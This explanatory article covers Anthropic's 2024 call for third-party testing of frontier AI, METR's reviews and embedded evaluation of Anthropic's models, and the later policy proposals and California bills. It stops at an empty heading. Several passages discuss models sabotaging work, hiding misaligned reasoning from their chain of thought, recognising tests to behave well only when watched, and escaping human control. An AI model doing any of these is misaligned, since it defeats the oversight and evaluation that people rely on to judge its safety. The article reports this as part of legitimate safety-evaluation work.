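# Anthropic's 2024 proposal for third-party testing of frontier AI systems

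## What the March 2024 post proposed

In third-party testing, a body other than the developer tests an AI model or checks the developer's own tests. In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, posted on 25 March 2024, Anthropic asked governments to help build a system of such testing for the most powerful models, pay for part of it, and eventually make a few tests compulsory.

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). It makes Claude, a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, trained with very large amounts of computation.

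In early 2024 Anthropic tested its models under a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by the catastrophic harm they could do and matched safeguards to each level. It promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective training computation. It also promised to pause training or delay release if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. The company has since rewritten the policy, most recently as version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

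The post relied on two American public bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the new US AI Safety Institute housed within it. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute to carry out duties under its October 2023 executive order on AI. In the Commerce Department's February 2024 press release *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, said its mandate was to write guidelines, evaluate models and do fundamental research.

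### The case for outside tests

Most safety regulation is organized by use, with one agency approving medicines and another setting rules for cars. Anthropic's argument started from the fact that frontier models have no single use. It called Claude, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT "everything machines" because other firms adapt them to a vast number of purposes. Every product built on a model inherits some of its abilities and faults, so a weakness in one model could appear in both a tutoring service and a bank's software, while the regulators of schools and banks each examine only their own sector. Anthropic wanted a test of the underlying model to supplement the sector rules, not replace them.

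Anthropic said the models of 2024 needed oversight in three areas: election integrity, harmful discrimination and misuse that threatens national security. For later models it added accidents, such as a model inserting security holes into code it writes, or taking steps during a long task that contradict what its user intended. The company granted that such behaviour is hard to measure, and argued for building the measuring tools early as a precaution.

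Anthropic already had its own testing policy, the RSP, and noted with some satisfaction that other developers were adopting similar ones. But it argued that third-party testing was still needed because these policies left each decision to a single private company. Outsiders have little reason to trust a company that assesses itself, and a company that assesses itself strictly cannot make its competitors do the same. The RSP illustrates the problem of trust, since it bound Anthropic to accept less outside checking than the post called for. Anthropic had taken advice on its tests from ARC Evals, an outside group that specialised in testing whether models can act and copy themselves without human help, but reports on compliance went to the company's own board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies. External audits of the safeguards appeared only in a tentative sketch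 of ASL-4, a level that Anthropic had not yet defined.

Anthropic then pointed to food, medicine, cars and aerospace, where safety standards and testing are normal. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who considers outside testing an extraordinary imposition, but a weaker guide to how the testing would go. A crash test measures a known kind of failure by a settled procedure, whereas Anthropic had conceded in the RSP that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a generative model's abilities. If a model produces no dangerous result in a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to elicit it.

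The remaining argument was political. Anthropic warned that a major accident would probably provoke hurried regulation, which could produce a "worst of both worlds" in which the rules stifle the industry without making anyone safer, so it argued for designing careful rules beforehand. The company offered no historical case in support, so the warning is a forecast, and it appeals to developers' self-interest as much as to the public's. It also explains the proposal's timing, because Anthropic thought a testing system would take a long time to build and wanted work to start before anyone urgently needed it.

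### How the testing would work

Under the plan, industry, government and academic researchers would first agree on what an AI safety test should contain, before any part of the plan became law. Companies would then do trial runs, sometimes with a third party watching, to learn whether the tests worked, whether developers could feasibly run them and whether outsiders could confirm the results. Anthropic expected some form of third-party testing to eventually become a legal requirement for deploying models widely. But it said that the right standards were not obvious in 2024 and that the way to learn them was to build a prototype and collect evidence.

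Testing would have two stages. Companies would first run a very fast, automated test on their own systems. It would cover many kinds of risk and lean towards avoiding false negatives, cases where a dangerous model passes. If this test found a possible problem, a slower and more thorough one would follow, probably led by human experts in elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. The RSP already contained a small version of this idea, in which Anthropic might give a model a simple multiple-choice test on some risk and run the expensive evaluation only if the model scored well.

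Suppose, as an illustration, that a regime runs 200 checks on a model, and 10 of them concern dangerous capabilities that the model has. The automated stage catches 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 20% of the other 190 checks, which makes 38 false alarms. The experts then examine 9 + 38 = 47 cases instead of 200, less than a quarter of the work. About four in five of those cases are false alarms, because the screen flags whenever it is in doubt. The experts never see the capability that the automated stage missed, so they can't correct the error.

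If the company tired of false alarms and made the screen less sensitive, it might wrongly flag only 10% of the 190 harmless checks but catch only 7 of the 10 dangerous ones. The experts would then have 19 + 7 = 26 cases to examine, a little over half as many as before, but the screen would miss three dangerous capabilities. This is presumably why Anthropic wanted the screen to err toward false alarms. The company running the screen would be under pressure to make it less sensitive, because its own release has to wait for the experts.

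Anthropic wanted trusted third parties to audit companies' testing procedures as well as administer tests, and an auditor could reduce this weakness by checking what the screen let through. In the first version of the example, 153 checks go unflagged. An auditor who re-examined 30 of them at random would have roughly one chance in five of finding the missed capability, so a spot check helps only a little. An audit of why the screen misses things is more promising. Anthropic had described one cause in the RSP. A model with safety training may refuse a dangerous request although it has the underlying ability, and a crude automated test could score the refusal as inability. In the RSP, Anthropic also set its warning thresholds somewhat below the level of real concern, to leave a margin for error. In the post, it kept the preference for false alarms but not the margin, and it did not say whether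 the company, a contractor or a government should conduct the expert stage.

### Compulsory tests, testers and money

Anthropic wanted the law to require only a small set of tests, and only where companies have poor incentives to govern themselves on the matter and the gain in public safety outweighs the burden of the rule. It wanted the testing regime to cover only the largest systems, those that use the most computation, which would leave out the vast majority of AI systems.

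National security was the one area where Anthropic thought third-party tests could already help. It proposed identifying capabilities that could endanger a country if misused, such as a real ability to speed up the making of biological weapons or to carry out complex cyberattacks, and testing models for them. Some of the relevant knowledge is classified, so only certain governments can do this work. If one of its own models had such a capability, Anthropic said it would remove the capability from the widely available version or restrict it to customers whose identity it had checked, and would make sure the relevant government agencies knew. Anthropic listed election integrity and discrimination alongside national security at the start of the post, but it named no test for either and no body to run one.

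Anthropic expected private firms, universities and government agencies all to run tests. Private firms would build and run tests under contract, as Gryphon Scientific had already done for Anthropic, and might also carry out tests required by law, much as accounting firms audit other companies' books. Universities, where many researchers already had free or subsidised access to models, might run testing programmes, some of them under government supervision. Government agencies would directly conduct relatively few tests, chiefly on national security. In a footnote, Anthropic also mentioned regulatory markets, in which developers buy and sell testing services and compete to make their systems safer, but it did not say whether it favoured the idea.

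Anthropic proposed that countries coordinate through shared standards and mutual recognition agreements. Under such an agreement, one country accepts another's test results, so developers don't have to repeat the same tests in every market. Anthropic gave the point a single line and did not address the difficulty that governments are least likely to show each other their tests in national security, the area where it wanted to begin.

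Anthropic wanted public money for the people and computers this would need. It asked for more funding for NIST and the AI Safety Institute, for the use of the Department of Energy's supercomputers in AI testing, and for a National AI Research Resource, a publicly funded computing facility where academic researchers could study frontier models and build their own. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) had already complained of stagnant funding for NIST's AI work and recommended an increase of $15 million over the 2023 level, $5 million of which NIST had itself requested. It argued that regulators cannot hold a system to a safety threshold until someone can measure whether the system meets it.

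The US AI Safety Institute needed funding. In its report on the institute's first appointments, VentureBeat said it was unclear where the money would come from, because NIST, with a staff of about 3,400 and a yearly budget of just over $1.6 billion, was itself short of funds. The wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* puts the institute's initial budget at $10 million as of March 2024, the month Anthropic made its proposal.

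Anthropic also listed five things it would do itself. It would treat the RSP as a prototype of a testing regime and share what it learned. It would try out third-party assessment of its models with contractors and government partners. It would deepen its red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find out what harm it can do. It would press governments to fund the agencies and organisations that could develop tests, and encourage them to build national research clouds, which are public computing facilities like the one it wanted for the United States. The RSP work and the red teaming were already under way, and the two promises about governments were to lobby them. Only the trial of third-party assessment committed Anthropic to letting someone else examine its models, and the company did not say when the trial would happen or how many models it would cover, and did not commit to publishing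 the results.

### Openly released models

Testing before deployment suits a company like Anthropic, which keeps its models on its own servers and sells access, better than a developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Anthropic praised open research, credited it with much of the field's progress, and judged that the vast majority of AI systems in 2024, perhaps all of them, were safe to release openly. It also argued that if later, more capable models can do serious damage, the norms of open release at the frontier will have to change, but it said that whether they can was still unresolved.

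The reasoning depends on what a developer can still do after releasing a model. If someone finds a dangerous misuse of a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can add classifiers, which are programs that detect and block attempts at the misuse, or limit fine-tuning (further training on new data) to customers it has identified and bound by contract. A developer that has published the weights can do neither. It would have to train the model before release to resist the misuse and also find a way to preserve that resistance when someone else fine-tunes the model to remove it. Anthropic conceded that this would be very costly but thought it necessary.

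Anthropic acknowledged that it "is not an impartial actor here" because it mainly develops proprietary systems, and that it lacks the legitimacy to decide what open developers may release. It saw this as a further reason for third-party testing. It argued that bodies that people broadly accept as legitimate should define a narrow set of serious misuses and dangerous behaviours, then apply the same tests to open and closed models.

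Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, and handing the decision to someone else is the right response. But the same test could affect open and closed developers differently. In its RSP, Anthropic estimated that further training at less than 1% of a model's original training cost could almost certainly remove its safety training, and noted that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights to pass the red-teaming required for ASL-3. If a neutral body adopted a similar standard, a closed model could pass with the help of filters on the company's servers while an equally capable open model failed. That outcome is defensible, since the risks differ. Still, choosing whether to test the model alone or together with its maker's safeguards would settle much of the argument over open release before any testing began, and Anthropic did not specify which to test.

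### As little regulation as would work

Anthropic called its approach "minimal viable policy". It argued that rules burden both the companies that follow them and the government that enforces them, and are hard to remove once passed, so advocates should ask for the least that would produce a good result. It also warned that inaccurate tests would achieve nothing of substance, even if they were easy to administer, and that accurate tests would favour wealthier companies and shut out smaller ones if they were hard to administer. It added that testing capacity independent of the large companies would reduce the risk of regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the regulated industry.

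The post said little about what a "minimal" policy must achieve, which left the word undefined, though starting small makes sense when nobody yet knows which tests work. Anthropic restricted the regime to the systems that use the most computation but gave no threshold, so no developer could tell from the post whether its next model would be covered. It also set no pass mark, although its RSP of six months earlier had contained criteria more definite than anything in the post. The RSP counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and treated success on half the tasks in a set as a warning sign of dangerous autonomy.

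Anthropic also did not say who could stop a release. A legal requirement to test models before wide deployment could let a regulator block a model that fails, or it could require only that the developer run the test and report the result before deciding for itself whether to deploy. The post is compatible with both readings. It also tied the expected requirement to deploying models widely, although the RSP dealt separately with the danger of merely possessing a model, which could be stolen or escape control during internal use.

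Under the proposal, governments would fund their own testing bodies. The post did not specify who would pay private testers, and only compared them to accounting firms, whose clients choose and pay them. Anthropic did not address whether a developer should be able to choose and pay the firm that tests its model, though this could affect the firm's independence.

The remaining omission, access, drew a comment almost at once. Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) posted the text on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the day it came out. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, replied there. He thanked Anthropic for being open about wanting a minimal policy, but asked why it had written "testing" when most people in the field were talking about "auditing", and why it had not mentioned how much access the testers would get. He would have liked Anthropic to commit either to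 giving auditors data, documentation and details of its methods, or to building secure ways for them to examine a model's inner workings. Casper had a stake in the question as lead author of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which had argued that testers who can only query a model and read its answers are poorly placed to find its faults.

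His question about the word mattered because an audit requires more access than a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. An outsider can run a test in the narrow sense through the same interface as any customer, without learning how the company trained the model, what its own tests found or whether it kept its promises. Anthropic had briefly listed audits of testing procedures among its key ingredients, but such an audit can check very little without access to a company's records. Two and a half years later, Anthropic made its answer on access explicit in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), announcing that it had begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier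 models, access like that of its own employees.

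## How outsiders have tested Anthropic's models

In March 2023, a year before the post, Anthropic said it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. METR had advised on Claude's early tests under its former name, ARC Evals, so some people assumed it was already doing this. METR said nobody should consider it to have "audited" Claude or OpenAI's GPT-4, because its work on both had been either research collaboration or an informal pilot of what an audit might involve. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release, and it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

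The trial of third-party assessment that Anthropic promised in 2024, with contractors and government partners, had little to build on. On the government side, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 and published the results themselves. They called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Anthropic took part voluntarily, and neither institute could have stopped the release.

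### The "fabricated option"

Late in 2024, participants in an online discussion of Anthropic's safety policy asked why nobody was auditing the company. An Anthropic employee replied that they knew of no outside body able to do it, and cited METR's own disclaimer. Third-party audit therefore seemed to them a "fabricated option", one that critics could imagine but Anthropic could not choose. The employee added that Anthropic had committed to asking outside experts to comment on its capability and safeguards reports, and was funding new evaluators.

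One critic read the same disclaimer differently, arguing that Anthropic could change both the non-disclosure agreement and the poor access that METR had blamed. Anthropic could share models before release, give METR closer access to them and let it publish its findings. The critic also pointed out that an audit can cover a company's security and procedures as well as its models.

In a reply, METR's side partly agreed with the employee. METR was short of staff and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading company. But it thought companies' willingness to share access and information was the greater constraint, especially for work that needs few people, such as reviewing a policy or test protocol, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe. METR's side added that it would be misleading to conclude that Anthropic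 was eager for outside oversight and that nobody could usefully provide it.

Later events mostly support METR's view. METR used a small team both to go through a checklist with Anthropic in 2025 and to work inside the company in 2026. The employee was right that no outsider had yet audited a frontier developer in the full sense, but an organisation can hardly learn to do so without access. However, Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff, and sharing an unreleased model makes leaks more likely.

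### What each kind of access allows

In a 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues distinguished three kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to a model and studies its outputs. This can prove that a model does something harmful if the tester finds an input that triggers the behavior, but it gives little assurance about untested inputs.

White-box access lets a tester work directly with the model's weights, the values it computes internally while processing an input, and the gradients, which show how small changes would alter its output. The tester can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. The tester can also fine-tune the model, for example to remove its refusals and find out whether it can do the dangerous things it had refused to do.

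Outside-the-box access means access to information about how the company built and deployed the model, such as its training methods, code, data and internal test results. It lets an outsider judge whether the company's own tests were sound and design new tests for areas where problems are likely.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, defines a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. They range from an audit of a system within a fixed period to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's published reviews of Anthropic belong near the lower end because they have relied heavily on documents and answers from Anthropic.

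### METR's review of October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) best shows how this works in practice. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous, misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR checked that argument from 20 August to 28 October without running new tests of the models. Customers were already using both models, so the review could not have affected their release.

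Anthropic showed METR the full, unredacted risk report and a draft review of it by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR also saw sample data from Anthropic's alignment assessments and the internal evidence behind the decision that Opus 4 had not reached the ASL-4 threshold for autonomy. METR then gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its measured abilities. Another was that METR had enough access to draw out performance close to the best Anthropic had seen internally.

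One of these questions revealed a mistake by Anthropic. Developers learn a good deal from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but this is weaker evidence if training has pushed the model to keep certain thoughts out of it. Anthropic at first answered that such pressure had been negligible, and querying Opus 4 from outside could not have shown otherwise. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

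METR had limited means of checking the answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, to see whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the effective computation used for each model, and it was not free to publish the company's answers to the checklist.

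METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. Its main objection was that the model might do a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down, and that Anthropic's evaluations might not reveal this. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report.

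Under the non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic examined the review before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR said the examination had not led it to alter any of its conclusions. METR also judged that Anthropic had made only small, reasonable redactions to its own report. But only an informal understanding limited Anthropic to checking for leaks of confidential information, so METR's freedom to disagree in public depended partly on Anthropic's goodwill.

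### Risk reports under the new RSP

In February 2026, in version 3 of its RSP, Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review them. It also dropped its unconditional promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought all developers should do together. The new policy is more open but less firm, because Anthropic can now publish a risk report, receive a critical review and carry on without pausing.

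The reviews have at least been critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

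METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and it published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could see what it had thought of the first version.

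METR also had more access than in 2025. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on material from a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, with the raw chains of thought, during a month-long assessment. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

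### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic made the pledge unilaterally, but Amodei also wanted governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

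The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced on 18 September that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead work on red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for this work over five years. Anthropic is paying for the work directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), though it would prefer pooled or government funding. The company acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

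METR's placement inside Anthropic became public on 15 October. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the material and report evidence and reasoned conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

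On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms of the study. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees was at the company between 12 August and 29 October, so its work began before Amodei's pledge. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

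METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of a general index of model capabilities, on which progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the analysis.

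Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

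Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote a smaller METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, yet the company removed nothing. The most likely explanation is that there was little to remove, because they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. Evaluators who see more confidential information will have more that they can't publish. The November redactions therefore don't prove bad faith, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgement where it once relied on Anthropic's.

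That is still an improvement, because METR's judgement differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the report was less certain, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning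 threshold.

By this point Anthropic had kept its 2024 promise to try third-party assessment, and had gone well beyond it by letting METR publish disagreements on matters that could affect the company's reputation. Within weeks of pledging to embed evaluators, it had also begun to do so. But Anthropic still decides whom to admit, how long they stay and, within limits, which evidence the public sees. The pledge is no more binding than the company's promise to pause, which it withdrew after less than three years.

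### Few evaluators and uncertain tests

Even if a company gave every outside tester access, there would be too few evaluators. METR's autumn study took two and a half people eleven weeks to examine one question at one developer. Doing the same work continuously at all four companies in METR's spring exercise would take ten people full-time, without covering biological weapons, cyberattacks or security. Funding from Accenture and Anthropic may ease the shortage, but training competent evaluators takes time. In the EconoTimes report, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

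The tests themselves are a harder problem. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported widespread questions about the state of the science and evaluators' independence. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark.

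A model that recognises a test makes this worse, because it may behave well in the test but not in ordinary use. In its 2025 review, METR thought that Opus 4 might learn to recognise evaluations without showing it in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out. Embedded evaluators can partly address the problem because they can study how a company trained a model as well as how it behaves in tests. METR also recommended testing whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use, ideally after fine-tuning it to tell them apart.

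## How Anthropic's policy demands changed, 2023 to 2026

In its March 2024 post, Anthropic predicted that the law would one day require outside tests, but left open what should happen to a model that failed one. It had given a firmer answer in June 2023, in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was collecting advice on how to hold AI developers to account.

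### The 2023 submission

Anthropic asked the government to make external red teaming a precondition for releasing advanced AI systems. A central body such as NIST could do the testing, or many outside researchers could do it through developers' APIs. Anthropic also wanted researchers to establish a risk threshold, after which the law could require every model to be evaluated against it. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment, notify regulators and wait until adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic did not say who would judge the safeguards.

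The submission also dealt with access, which Casper found missing from the 2024 post. Anthropic told the NTIA that auditors could not properly assess a highly capable model with an ordinary customer's access and needed to be able to fine-tune it. Anthropic was building a tool that would let ARC do so without handling the weights. It also suggested that auditors work inside companies for a time, as METR's team did three years later. It wanted developers to register large training runs with their government before starting them, and suggested a cutoff of 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps).

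Anthropic wanted these measures phased in. Nearly everyone skilled at red teaming worked for the AI companies, so it wanted good external testers to exist before the law required developers to use them. It also warned policymakers against setting static standards while the science was still new. The 2024 post kept this order but dropped the halt and the detail about access.

### The letters on SB 1047

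In 2024 Anthropic had to respond to a specific bill, California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety and security protocols, including enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued a developer for large penalties over a poor protocol even if no harm had occurred.

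On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written. Its main objection was to this "pre-harm enforcement". It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked and that the state might impose the wrong ones. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the RSP and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

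Anthropic proposed requiring every covered company to publish a protocol but letting it decide the contents. The state could act before a catastrophe only if a company had no protocol, failed to implement it or lied about it, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise the law would rely on deterrence, by making a developer share liability for a catastrophe if a defect in its protocol had contributed to it. Anthropic's many amendments included no outside test or audit. Deterrence gives a company a reason to test its models carefully, but it doesn't give anyone else a chance to find a mistake before it causes harm, and it weakens when the possible damage is greater than the company could pay.

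The legislature adopted some of the amendments. On 21 August, in a letter signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. By then the bill required developers to commission audits, but not to follow the auditors' recommendations, and Anthropic listed the audit requirement among its concerns. A state agency could issue binding rules for the auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its vague requirement of "reasonable care". Anthropic thought this could produce a well-functioning audit system or, if the state handled it badly, audits that missed the core safety questions. It was also uneasy that the attorney general could seek a court order against a developer before any harm had occurred.

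Five months after calling for third-party testing, Anthropic was lukewarm about a bill that would have required a form of it. In its letter on the bill, Anthropic raised fairly narrow objections and said it expected the burden to be manageable. It named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable, but did not list the audit requirement among the bill's benefits. It also said more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

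### Support for transparency laws

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a transparency law that requires developers to publish safety policies and report incidents but does not require models to pass any test. Anthropic endorsed it, praising its disclosure requirements and contrasting them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The company would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

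Under California's SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new frontier model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow SB 53 closely, also relies on disclosure. Anthropic supported RAISE and, in early 2026, Illinois's SB 315, and Amodei later described all three as transparency legislation. Such laws make it riskier for a company to lie about its tests, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

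### The Advanced AI Framework of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic again asked for more than disclosure. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), written mainly for the US federal government, proposed that governments require outside evaluation and give an agency a way to act on the results.

It would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that used five times that much computation, but earned $300 million and spent $600 million, would be exempt regardless of how dangerous its model was. The compute threshold is a tenth of the figure Anthropic suggested in 2023, so smaller firms would probably be exempt largely because of the financial tests. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic thought a threshold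 based on capabilities might become necessary as dangerous models became cheaper to train.

Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems escaping human control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. The list omits election integrity and discrimination, both prominent in the 2024 post. Each developer would publish a safety framework, certify every year that it had followed the framework, and report critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months. The public version of that report should lead readers to roughly the same conclusion about risk that they would reach if they had seen all the company's information.

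Each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards (the documents that describe a model's tests and behaviour), access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would then publish a review saying whether the report was informative and rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and where it disagreed with the company, especially about the level of each risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information, but otherwise the developer generally could not restrict what it published. Anthropic hoped that a government agency might eventually do this work alongside private evaluators or instead of them.

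Anthropic was less definite about what should follow a bad review. It recommended penalties for false statements and for skipping required evaluations, but it presented the power to block a model as a set of "possible approaches". In the version it described, an agency could act in four situations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
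- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic paired these powers with optional safeguards against overreach. The agency might have to sue for every remedy, with faster or provisional measures when a catastrophe was imminent. It would hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its actions in an expedited court review. Under another option, the agency could act only on the four listed grounds and never on its own assessment of risk. That would limit political abuse, but if a private evaluator missed a danger that only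 classified knowledge would reveal, the agency could not act on its own evidence.

The evaluator reviews the developer's most recent risk report, but the framework does not require that review to be finished before a new model goes on sale. The 2023 proposal was stricter because it required external red teaming before release.

Anthropic said Congress should override state law only by enacting a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, the override should cover only specific functions such as catastrophic-risk testing and evaluator licensing, and courts should resolve ambiguities in the states' favour. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a developer from liability under other laws.

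| | March 2024 post | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems using the most computation; no figure | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that also meet a revenue or spending test |
| Risks | National security, elections and discrimination; accidents in later models | Biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, automated research |
| Tester | Companies, private contractors, universities and governments | The developer, plus at least one independent evaluator |
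| Access | Not specified | Unredacted reports, the most capable models, answers to questions |
| Legal force | A few compulsory tests, eventually | Compulsory evaluation within six months of enactment |
| Consequence of failure | Not specified | Options include fines, a ban on further deployments and limits on models in use |

### Amodei's explanation

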